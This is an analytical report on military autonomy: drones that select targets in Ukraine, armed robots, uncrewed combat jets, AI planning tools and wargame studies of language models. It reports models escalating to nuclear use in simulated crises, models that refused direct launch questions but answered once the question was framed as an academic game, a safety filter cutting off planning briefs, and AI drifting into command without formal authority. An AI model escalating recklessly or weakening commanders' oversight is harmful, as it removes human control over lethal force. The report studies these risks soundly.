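The Fourth Law claims its guidance module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A fivefold gain is possible only where pilots without the module hit with at most one drone in five. That is plausible under heavy jamming, but the claim comes from the module's seller. The company also says the module adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone, which implies a drone costing $750 to $1,500. The module would add nearly 40% to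 the price of the cheapest attack drones, which cost about $400.

Choosing a target seems to be harder for AI than following one. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems said its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, but that is the program's own score for a match and may differ from the share it gets right. Enemies also try to fool recognition software. Russia changed the paint on its aircraft and put tyres on them after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in 2025.

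Experts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press in spring 2026 that no drone yet combined navigation, search, target selection and attack. But one of them, a drone developer called "Walrus", said that both sides had the capability and were not using it widely. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cut off their operators. These accounts are compatible if "exist" means that an army can issue a reliable product in large numbers. A few working prototypes could kill people without meeting that standard. The Cipher Brief concludes that full autonomy "remains rare".

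Attacks without a human choosing the target are most likely to spread in air defence, because the target is usually another machine. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In that respect it resembles a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Outlook India reported that other new interceptors, described by Ukraine's defence ministry in June 2026, still need an operator to select the incoming drone and order the attack, but do most of the rest themselves.

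Software also chooses what people see before they approve a strike. Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras, and people then validate the targets and allocate the weapons. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of the 12,000 would take 4,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 100 people. Ukraine is very short of soldiers, but its army is big enough to find 100 reviewers if it considers the job important.

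### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of an attack in which no person chose the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator, and searched for targets on their own.

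Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they found in the area and that nobody could watch through their cameras, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Tom's Hardware reports that pilots later inspected the area with other drones and concluded that the ten drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit one truck. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial.

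This is weak evidence that an AI has killed people at its own discretion, though Tom's Hardware calls it the most compelling yet. The claim comes from one man with an interest in the reputation of Ukrainian drones, who made it two years later at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The inspection may show that soldiers died there, but it is hard to show what killed them on a front full of artillery and piloted drones. If the software kept no record of its decisions, there would be little else to check.

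The account is technically plausible because the drones didn't have to be good at recognition. If everything in an area counts as a target, the software only has to detect a person or a vehicle, not distinguish a Russian from a Ukrainian or a fighter from a medic. The safety of anyone who shouldn't be attacked would depend on the people who chose the area and the moment of launch.

Small Wars Journal writes that, if true, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. An earlier report, by a UN panel in 2021, described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not establish that any had killed someone on its own. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that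 Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. He reported no deaths from those tests.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six Molniya drones, which are small fixed-wing aircraft, flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed the station, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. PRM.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, published the same day, reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

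Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told The New York Times that software had chosen the drone's target. They believed it was looking for propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the station. Some parts of the case that software chose the target are stronger than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| No operator was in contact with the drones | Investigators found cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and the group sent no radio signals | Strong |
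| Drones of this type carried a computer able to recognise objects | Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were | Strong |
| The fatal drone carried the same system | Ukrainian officials described its module, but the newspaper's article did not show its wreckage | Moderate |
| The software could select targets from learned categories | Ukrainian experts read unencrypted code and images on the module | Moderate |
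| The drone was heading for the propane tanks | Investigators inferred this from the categories of object in the code | Weak |

The missing antenna does not by itself show that the drone chose its own target. A cruise missile can fly to a preprogrammed point without any contact with an operator, and the terrain images on the module would help a drone do the same. The code is the main evidence that this drone did more than that. That evidence comes from Ukrainian experts, who know the weapons well but belong to one side in the war. Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed their account.

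Other attacks provide some supporting evidence. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another Molniya that hit a Ukrainian facility and carried only a camera and a computer, with no visible control antenna. The drones could probably choose their own final targets, but it is less certain that the one that killed three people was doing so when it crashed into the wall.

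Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". But on the Ukrainian account, machines made only some of the decisions. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software probably chose which part of it to hit. The drone killed people whom neither the operators nor the software had picked out. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building or aborted the attack, but might also have gone ahead.

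Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites the Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia cases as signs that people are already handing parts of targeting to machines. That is a reasonable reading of the Zaporizhzhia case, but the Russian operators seem to have given the software a much narrower choice than the one Kokhanovskyy described, since they sent it to a particular site.

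### Armed robots on the ground

In summer 2025, a ground robot with a machine gun held a Ukrainian position for 45 days in place of infantry. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that it was a Droid TW 12.7 operated from about 10 kilometres away. The Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform reports in *Our terminator* (2025) that operators controlled it from a shelter and that the unit lost nobody. According to The Cipher Brief, the machines were reloaded every 48 hours, which would mean about 22 times.

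This story comes mainly from the 3rd Army Corps, whose soldiers ran the operation and which released a video of it. Even if the corps's account is accurate, the soldiers moved themselves out of danger but kept control of the gun, so the story does not show a machine deciding whom to shoot.

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The great majority carried supplies. Some robots now drive themselves. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* describes one that travelled nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, along a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand. The soldiers said this left them freer to watch for mines and enemy drones. Self-driving is useful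 for collecting the wounded, but it doesn't affect who decides to fire.

Robots have also attacked in groups. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan recounts how Ukrainian forces near the village of Lyptsi used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones in December 2024 to watch the enemy, clear mines and fire machine guns. In November 2026, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones had defeated a Ukrainian assault by 28 armed robots. The account comes from Russian sources, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, which adds that some of the robots carried grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons. The "zero soldiers" in Axe's title means that none advanced with the robots, though people could still have been steering them all from a few kilometres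 back.

A remote operator can accept a surrender, which would be difficult for a robot on its own. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a remotely piloted Ukrainian robot near Lyman in January 2026, the Lowy Institute reports. The operator had to understand that they were giving up and hold fire. A robot programmed to shoot any soldier in its sector would have needed some way to recognise a surrender and tell a real one from a trick.

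### Fighter aircraft

American research on autonomous air combat began with dogfights, the close-range fights in which reaction speed matters most. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulated contest held by DARPA. The program always had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would not. In September 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. The trials showed that software could fly the manoeuvres, but neither aircraft fired live weapons, so the trials did not test whether software should decide when to shoot.

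The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters, under a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. According to Hindustan Times, it ordered two designs into production on 17 June 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at close to $30 million each, about a third of the price of an F-35. The Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft, and the YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' software mid-flight. A software update could therefore change how much the aircraft decides for itself without changing its appearance.

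By late September, the Air Force had received two aircraft at a base in Nevada for experiments. During a flight in October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directions to a YFQ-44A, whose software worked out how to follow them.

The pilot no longer operates such an aircraft in the ordinary sense. Small Wars Journal describes the programme as making sensing and coordination more autonomous while people still make the final decision to use force. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. If it is using the word as the Pentagon's directive does, that fits the journal's description, but it may only mean that the jets fly themselves under supervision.

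Whether a person chooses the target depends largely on how specific the pilot's instructions have to be. An order to "shoot down that bomber" would leave the choice with the pilot, while "clear the sky ahead of us" would give it to the software, even though a person had authorised the shooting. The Air Force's October experiment showed that the aircraft can follow high-level directions in flight, but it did not establish which orders a pilot may give when the aircraft carries live missiles.

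In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. A military researcher said the drones could plan their own routes when jammed. One person cannot fly 200 drones at once, but could still choose a single target for all of them.

### Operation, approval or command?

People no longer operate many of these weapons for at least part of an attack. Far fewer cases show that people have given up approval, and none clearly shows that they have given up command.

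| Case | Operation | Approval of each target | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with last-mile autonomy | Lost in the final seconds | Kept, because the pilot marks the target | Kept, but nobody can stop the attack if the link fails |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar | Lost, if the account is true | Lost, if the account is true | Weakened, because people chose the area but could not stop the attack |
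| Zaporizhzhia drone | Lost | Probably lost for the exact object, though people chose the site | Weakened, because nobody could recall the drone |
| Octopus interceptor | Lost during the interception | Lost | Kept, if supervisors can intervene |
| Robot that held a position for 45 days | Kept, from a distance | Kept | Kept |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Mostly lost | Kept, according to descriptions of the programme | Kept |

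Missiles that nobody can recall after launch are a precedent for the two cases in which command looks weakest. In both cases, people set the aim, chose the time and place, and could have refused to launch. In Zaporizhzhia, the drones came in waves, so commanders could also have stopped the next wave, but they could not recall a drone already in the air.

Accountability for attacks may be harder to preserve. A piloted drone can leave behind video, radio traffic and an operator who remembers the attack. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the software only because nobody had encrypted the module. If Russia encrypts the next one, investigators may recover a camera and a computer but still be unable to tell whether a person chose the target.

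## Could AI take over the planning and direction of a battle?

In Zaporizhzhia, people still decided to attack the petrol station. A headquarters makes that kind of decision for a whole force. If AI took over those decisions, people could lose command of an army even if soldiers still aimed and fired every weapon.

### What AI does in a headquarters today

A headquarters sets aims, assesses the situation, drafts plans, chooses among them, allocates forces and adjusts the plan once fighting begins. AI does much more of some of these tasks than of others.

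People still set the aims of a battle. The US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever software they use, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

AI is best established in reading the situation. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region such as the Pacific, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents, which are programs that work through a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and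 give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the network, and the Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands.

The Pentagon says that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets on its own. But it will do part of the choosing, because its agents will recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also lists campaign planning among Agent Network's uses, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon security official outside the programme described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but said that keeping track of how each one performs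 is a major challenge.

AI agents already speed up some staff work. One built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another cut the time for a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds, though the report was for World Cup security, not combat. Both figures come from the officer whose team built the tools, and neither measures accuracy.

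Allocating forces involves a lot of arithmetic, which suits software. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, give the example of a brigade moving from an airport to its objective. A talented planner needs several hours to estimate the time, fuel and ammunition the move would take. Barry and Wilcox think software could do it in seconds. They wouldn't trust a language model alone, because it may answer the same question differently each time, so they want it combined with software that follows fixed rules.

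*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes software for adjusting a battalion's plan in mid-battle. The software generates thousands of alternatives and revises its recommendations as conditions change. It uses field manuals to estimate who would win each engagement and how fast units would advance, so its advice would be poor against an enemy who fights in ways the manuals don't cover.

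### How well do AI planners do?

The US Air Force has published the most useful figures on drafting plans. In 2025 it ran three trials, called DASH, in which companies' software and military staff had to produce courses of action for the same kinds of problem. Courses of action are outline plans that assign tasks to forces.

| Trial | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | AI about 7 times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
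| DASH-2 | AI about 400 times as fast | Accuracy similar to people's, but some plans had subtle faults |
| DASH-3 | AI under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's |

In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. The faults were also hard to spot. Breaking Defense (2025) gives the example of a plan that did not account for which sensor would work in the weather.

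The third trial has attracted the most attention, but it was a hard test for the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship, and put them under pressure. The planners had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, which they often forgot or misremembered. One of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its software could read them. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation also didn't fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. A lieutenant who used the tools described some of their output as "about 80% solutions".

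Experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably have done much better than 48%. The result is still impressive, because planners in real wars also face unfamiliar problems and have little time to solve them. But drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out. If software got each step right 97% of the time, and nobody corrected its mistakes, all 13 would be right only about two-thirds of the time (0.97¹³ = 0.67).

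The US Army is testing a similar tool, COA-GPT, which it took to a large exercise in California in July 2026. Leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no error rates.

Before a military staff can draft a plan, it has to do mission analysis, which means defining the problem by working out which tasks an order implies, what the staff must assume and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on this step. For each of ten crisis scenarios, the models read ten to twelve invented staff documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then marked the briefs against requirements written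 by experts, 1,257 in total across the ten scenarios.

The best model met 62% of the criteria. Across the models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that had to be pieced together and 33% for judgements that appeared in no document. For example, in a scenario where US forces are protecting Cuban civilians while preparing plans for a possible change of regime, a good brief should include the risk that the planning could discredit the protection mission. Models were better at repeating the limits on an operation (72%) than at identifying the decisions it would force on the commander (38%). Most failures were omissions, which a busy officer could easily miss in a fluent brief.

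These scores can't be compared with human ones, because the researchers didn't commission any briefs from planning teams, which need a week or more to write one. The word limit also lowered the scores somewhat. One model's safety filter cut off every brief it wrote on one crisis and most of those on another, which would be a serious problem for a headquarters that depended on that model.

The Air Force trials and MA-Bench measure different things, but together they suggest that AI is much better at solving a military problem that people have prepared than at working out what the problem is.

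### Does cheap prediction make human judgement more valuable?

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that AI will make people more important in war, not less. Their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment* reasons roughly as follows:

1. Today's AI is a prediction technology, meaning that it uses data to fill in information people don't have.
2. A decision also requires judgement about which outcomes matter and how much.
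3. When one ingredient of a decision becomes cheap, people use more of it, and the other ingredients become more valuable.
4. War often provides poor data, because enemies hide and adapt, and goals that people dispute.
5. Armed forces that use more AI will therefore need more human judgement, along with better data.

A small calculation shows what they mean by judgement. Suppose software estimates a probability *p* that a building is an enemy command post. Destroying a command post would bring a benefit *B*, and hitting anything else would do harm *H*. On these terms alone, an attack is worthwhile only if

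*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If killing a family by mistake would do nine times as much harm as destroying a command post would do good, the commander should wait until the software is 90% sure the building is a command post. If the harm and benefit are equal, 50% is enough. Better sensors can improve that estimate, but someone still has to judge how much a family's lives weigh against a command post, and has to do so more often as the software finds more buildings.

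Goldfarb and Lindsay don't claim that people must make every decision. Their advice depends on the data and the goal:

| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Automate | Automation is premature |
| **Difficult or disputed goal** | People and machines work together | People decide |

Missile defence at sea is close to the top left. Striking buildings listed in an old database, as at Minab, belongs at the top right, where the goal is clear enough to make automation tempting even though bad data makes it dangerous.

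The first premise has held up worst. Language models are trained to predict text, but the text they now produce includes plans, rankings and recommendations. A program that ranks three plans makes a trade-off between casualties and time, whether or not anyone specified how. The third premise holds only if machines can't also supply judgement, because otherwise judgement becomes easy to obtain too.

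### Can judgement be written down or learned?

Experts can specify some of their judgement, but they disagree about the rest. To write their judgement down for MA-Bench, experts decided in advance which points matter and gave them weights, from 9 for a critical point to 2 for a useful detail, with penalties for harmful mistakes. A program could apply those weights without asking anyone. But when four trained planners marked the same 190 items, they split two against two on 26 of them, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

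Barry and Wilcox deny that AI can learn the judgement that command requires. They quote Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who call judgement "something AI technologies cannot do". On this view, AI generalises from past cases, while commanders have to form explanations for situations that have no precedent. That claim is too strong, because the models in MA-Bench made a third of the judgements that were not in any document. A third would be a poor score for a chief of staff, but nothing suggests that models cannot do better.

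Human judgement in war is often poor too. In another Modern War Institute article, Barry, Wilcox and Chase Metcalf cite the historian Marc Bloch, who served on a French army staff in 1940 and blamed France's defeat partly on commanders who thought slowly and lacked imagination. They use the case to argue for pairing senior leaders with AI, but it would equally support replacing those leaders if AI's judgement were better. Hill and Gerras, their colleagues at the War College, think human intuition will probably limit how well the United States can use its machines.

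Barry and Wilcox nevertheless want people to lead at the strategic level, with AI as an adviser. Below that, they expect headquarters to drift towards "minotaur" teams, in which AI decides, and they would allow this only where a leader has deliberately chosen it. They see the greatest danger in division and corps headquarters, which must react to the fighting while planning the next operation. One division's operations officer told them that short-staffed teams often find it easier "to edit than create". They would therefore put AI in the intelligence and artillery-planning sections but keep purely generative tools away from the teams that plan future operations, because they fear formulaic plans. They have tried teams of people and AI in classrooms and wargames, where conditions are very different from those in a corps headquarters under fire.

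Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strongest when judgement means deciding what a war is worth. A program could learn to predict a particular general's choices from past ones, but a government may want something different in the next war. Their argument is weaker when judgement means working out what a situation implies, because that is a skill and machines may well come to do it better. Goldfarb and Lindsay also show only that judgement will become more valuable, and a force in a hurry may still not use it.

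### What happens when language models run a crisis?

Researchers have tested the judgement of language models by putting them in charge of simulated countries. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

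The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT models with 214 national security experts. The experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and the models simulated the same teams. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. The models tested are now several generations old.

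In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action in private, so it could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

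At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, which a random accident in the simulation escalated to all-out war. No model made a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This could mean that a model that seems cautious in testing would behave differently under time pressure, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

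The rules probably account for much of the escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The models saw the results of every earlier turn, so they could learn that restraint loses territory. A real leader who escalates can lose allies, an economy or a capital city, and little in the game represented such losses. One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

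Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each, and asked them to pick from a short list of responses. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of choices and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of involving nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rules, the deadlines and the back-and-forth between rivals may explain the rest. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation.

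Jensen and colleagues found inconsistencies that may worry a commander seeking advice more than the averages do. All five answers to the same question matched in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and something milder on others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

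Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, with everything else kept the same. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the question was presented as an academic game.

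### What a simulated crisis can show

These experiments can reveal faults that would matter in a real headquarters. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question, an officer who asks once doesn't know how far to trust the answer. An officer who wants a particular answer could also keep asking until the model gives it. Researchers can find such problems with little effort because a model can play thousands of games.

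We can't infer from these experiments how often an AI would start a nuclear war. Nobody dies in a wargame, and the models may treat it as a strategy puzzle or as a story that calls for drama. Human players also know that a wargame isn't real, which is why Lamparth's direct comparison of models with people is valuable. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same choices, so their results don't show whether AI would be more reckless than a president.

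Short lists of options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "None of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation cases and 39% of the others, usually to combine options or attach conditions, as real advisers routinely do. No one proposes to put a bare chatbot in charge of nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of them. A military system would have its own instructions, data and software tools, and could behave better or worse than the model inside it.

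### When would an AI be in command?

Most obviously, AI could take over through a formal order that allows a system to move forces or start attacks without a person's approval. The Pentagon's April doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", although it also warns against relying too heavily on AI. AI could also gain this authority gradually. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that his staff decide daily and weekly which tasks their agents may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, people check all of the agents' work. After a few hundred small decisions about which tasks to hand over, the agents could be running much of an operation without any general having decided that they should.

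An AI could also command without formal authority if nobody could in practice refuse its advice. Sparrow and Henschke made this argument about soldiers with headsets. A general can refuse more easily than a soldier in the street because a general has a staff, several sources of information and usually more time, but a headquarters can lose all three. In the third Air Force trial, people needed about 19 minutes to draft a plan. A general with half an hour could therefore reject the software's plan and ask the staff for another, but one with ten minutes could only accept the plan, amend it or do nothing.

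Staff cuts would make refusal harder. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. A smaller headquarters is easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect. But the officers who produce information today are also learning to judge it, and if their jobs are cut, a general may eventually have nobody who can write a plan without the software or explain what is wrong with a plan.

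It also matters who narrows down the options. No commander can read 6,000 plans, so software has to pick a few. A commander who has told it to keep troops out of a town and hold a brigade in reserve has still set the limits of the operation. But if the software also decides what counts as a good plan, the plans the commander chooses from may all serve aims that no person set.

An exercise could test whether commanders really control the planning by secretly putting a serious flaw in the software's plan, such as leaving a brigade without fuel on the second day. The organisers would check whether the commander noticed, and whether the staff could produce a workable alternative before the forces had to move. This would be a better test than counting how often commanders overrule the software, since a commander with good software should rarely need to.

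## What drives states to hand decisions over, and what holds them back?

Before even capable software can take over a battle, a government or a commander has to delegate, which means giving a machine authority to make a class of decisions without case-by-case approval. Six pressures push states to delegate, and a different constraint counters each one.

| Pressure | Evidence for it | Does it require a machine to choose targets? | Main brake |
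|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strong in missile defence, weak in most other fighting | Yes, when only seconds remain | Friendly fire |
| Jammed communications | Strong, mainly from Ukraine | Only if the link fails before a person can pick the target | Commanders' wish to keep control |
| Shortage of soldiers | Strong for Ukraine | No, though remote control still needs operators | Liability |
| Fear of casualties | Strong | No, because remote control also protects soldiers | Public and allied opinion |
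| Cost per unit | Strong on prices, weak on any link to delegation | No | Unreliable weapons |
| Belief that the enemy will delegate | Officials often cite it, but confirmed cases are few | It depends on what happens if both sides do it | Accidental escalation |

A further brake, a ruler's fear of losing the army, can also act as a pressure, depending on the political system.

### Speed and jamming

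The case for speed is strongest in the last seconds before a missile hits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the Phalanx gun to argue that shrinking reaction times could make people in or on the loop liabilities. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, make a similar argument about combat between drones. A remotely piloted aircraft has to wait for its video to reach the pilot and for the pilot's command to come back. If that takes two seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers 600 metres before it responds, and an opponent whose software decides on board could shoot first.

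Most attack drones in Ukraine are slow, and people still choose most of their targets. Altmann and Sauer's prediction that speed would "reign supreme" in every kind of fighting therefore looks too broad nine years later.

Speed also multiplies mistakes. A gunner who misidentifies an aircraft makes one error, but a flaw in a program is present in every weapon that runs it. Suppose 200 interceptors share a fault that makes them treat friendly drones as hostile, and each can fire every ten seconds. If an officer takes 30 seconds to notice and shut them down, they could fire 600 times first. Altmann and Sauer think the risk of friendly fire at this pace gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the chain as a fail-safe. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that the risk is real and that a crew may fail to prevent it. This reason is weakest where a weapon has no friendly forces to hit, as around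 a lone ship at sea.

Of the six pressures, jamming is the best supported by battlefield evidence, since both armies in Ukraine have built drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. Altmann and Sauer point out that removing the link also stops an enemy from hijacking it and makes the weapon harder to find. But a pilot can often choose the target before the jamming starts or fly the drone by fibre-optic cable, so a machine has to make the choice only if the link fails before anyone has seen the target.

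A commander who sends out such a weapon can't call it back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want full control of their weapons, above all the most destructive ones. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber because he liked "the man in the loop". Russia has announced an exception, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon that could in theory wait for years off an enemy's coast.

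Soldiers can be just as wary. Horowitz cites a survey in which troops calling for air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone, even when both had the same capabilities. People pilot those drones remotely, so the troops wanted a pilot overhead and were objecting to more than machines that choose targets. The wish for control probably does a lot to discourage states from delegating decisions about nuclear weapons, but has little effect when the weapon is a $400 drone.

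### Soldiers, casualties and cost

When Mykhailo Fedorov became Ukraine's defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation, The Cipher Brief reports. Frontline units have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some have only 30%. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has worsened the shortage by attacking well behind the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Fedorov's first goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal was full autonomy.

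Remote operation moves pilots out of danger, but each drone still needs someone's attention and a link that Russia can jam. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a reason to use robots, but it becomes a strong reason to let the robots choose targets only when combined with jamming.

Removing operators also removes people who could be held responsible for a mistake. Altmann and Sauer note that nobody can court-martial a machine, and that it is unclear who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon caused disproportionate civilian deaths. That uncertainty ought to make officers cautious about launching one, but liability restrains people only if they expect an investigation, and a country fighting for its survival may worry more about stopping the enemy.

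Elected governments are particularly concerned about casualties. Altmann and Sauer argue that weapons without crews lower the political risk of using force. They quote Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, who warned that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other countries' territory. Remote control already offers most of the benefit of removing crews. The robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days kept its operators safe without choosing any targets.

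Voters who want fewer dead soldiers may still object to machines that kill on their own. Altmann and Sauer cite polling in which a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including 40% who strongly opposed them. The polling is at least nine years old, and opinion could change if voters thought an enemy was using such weapons.

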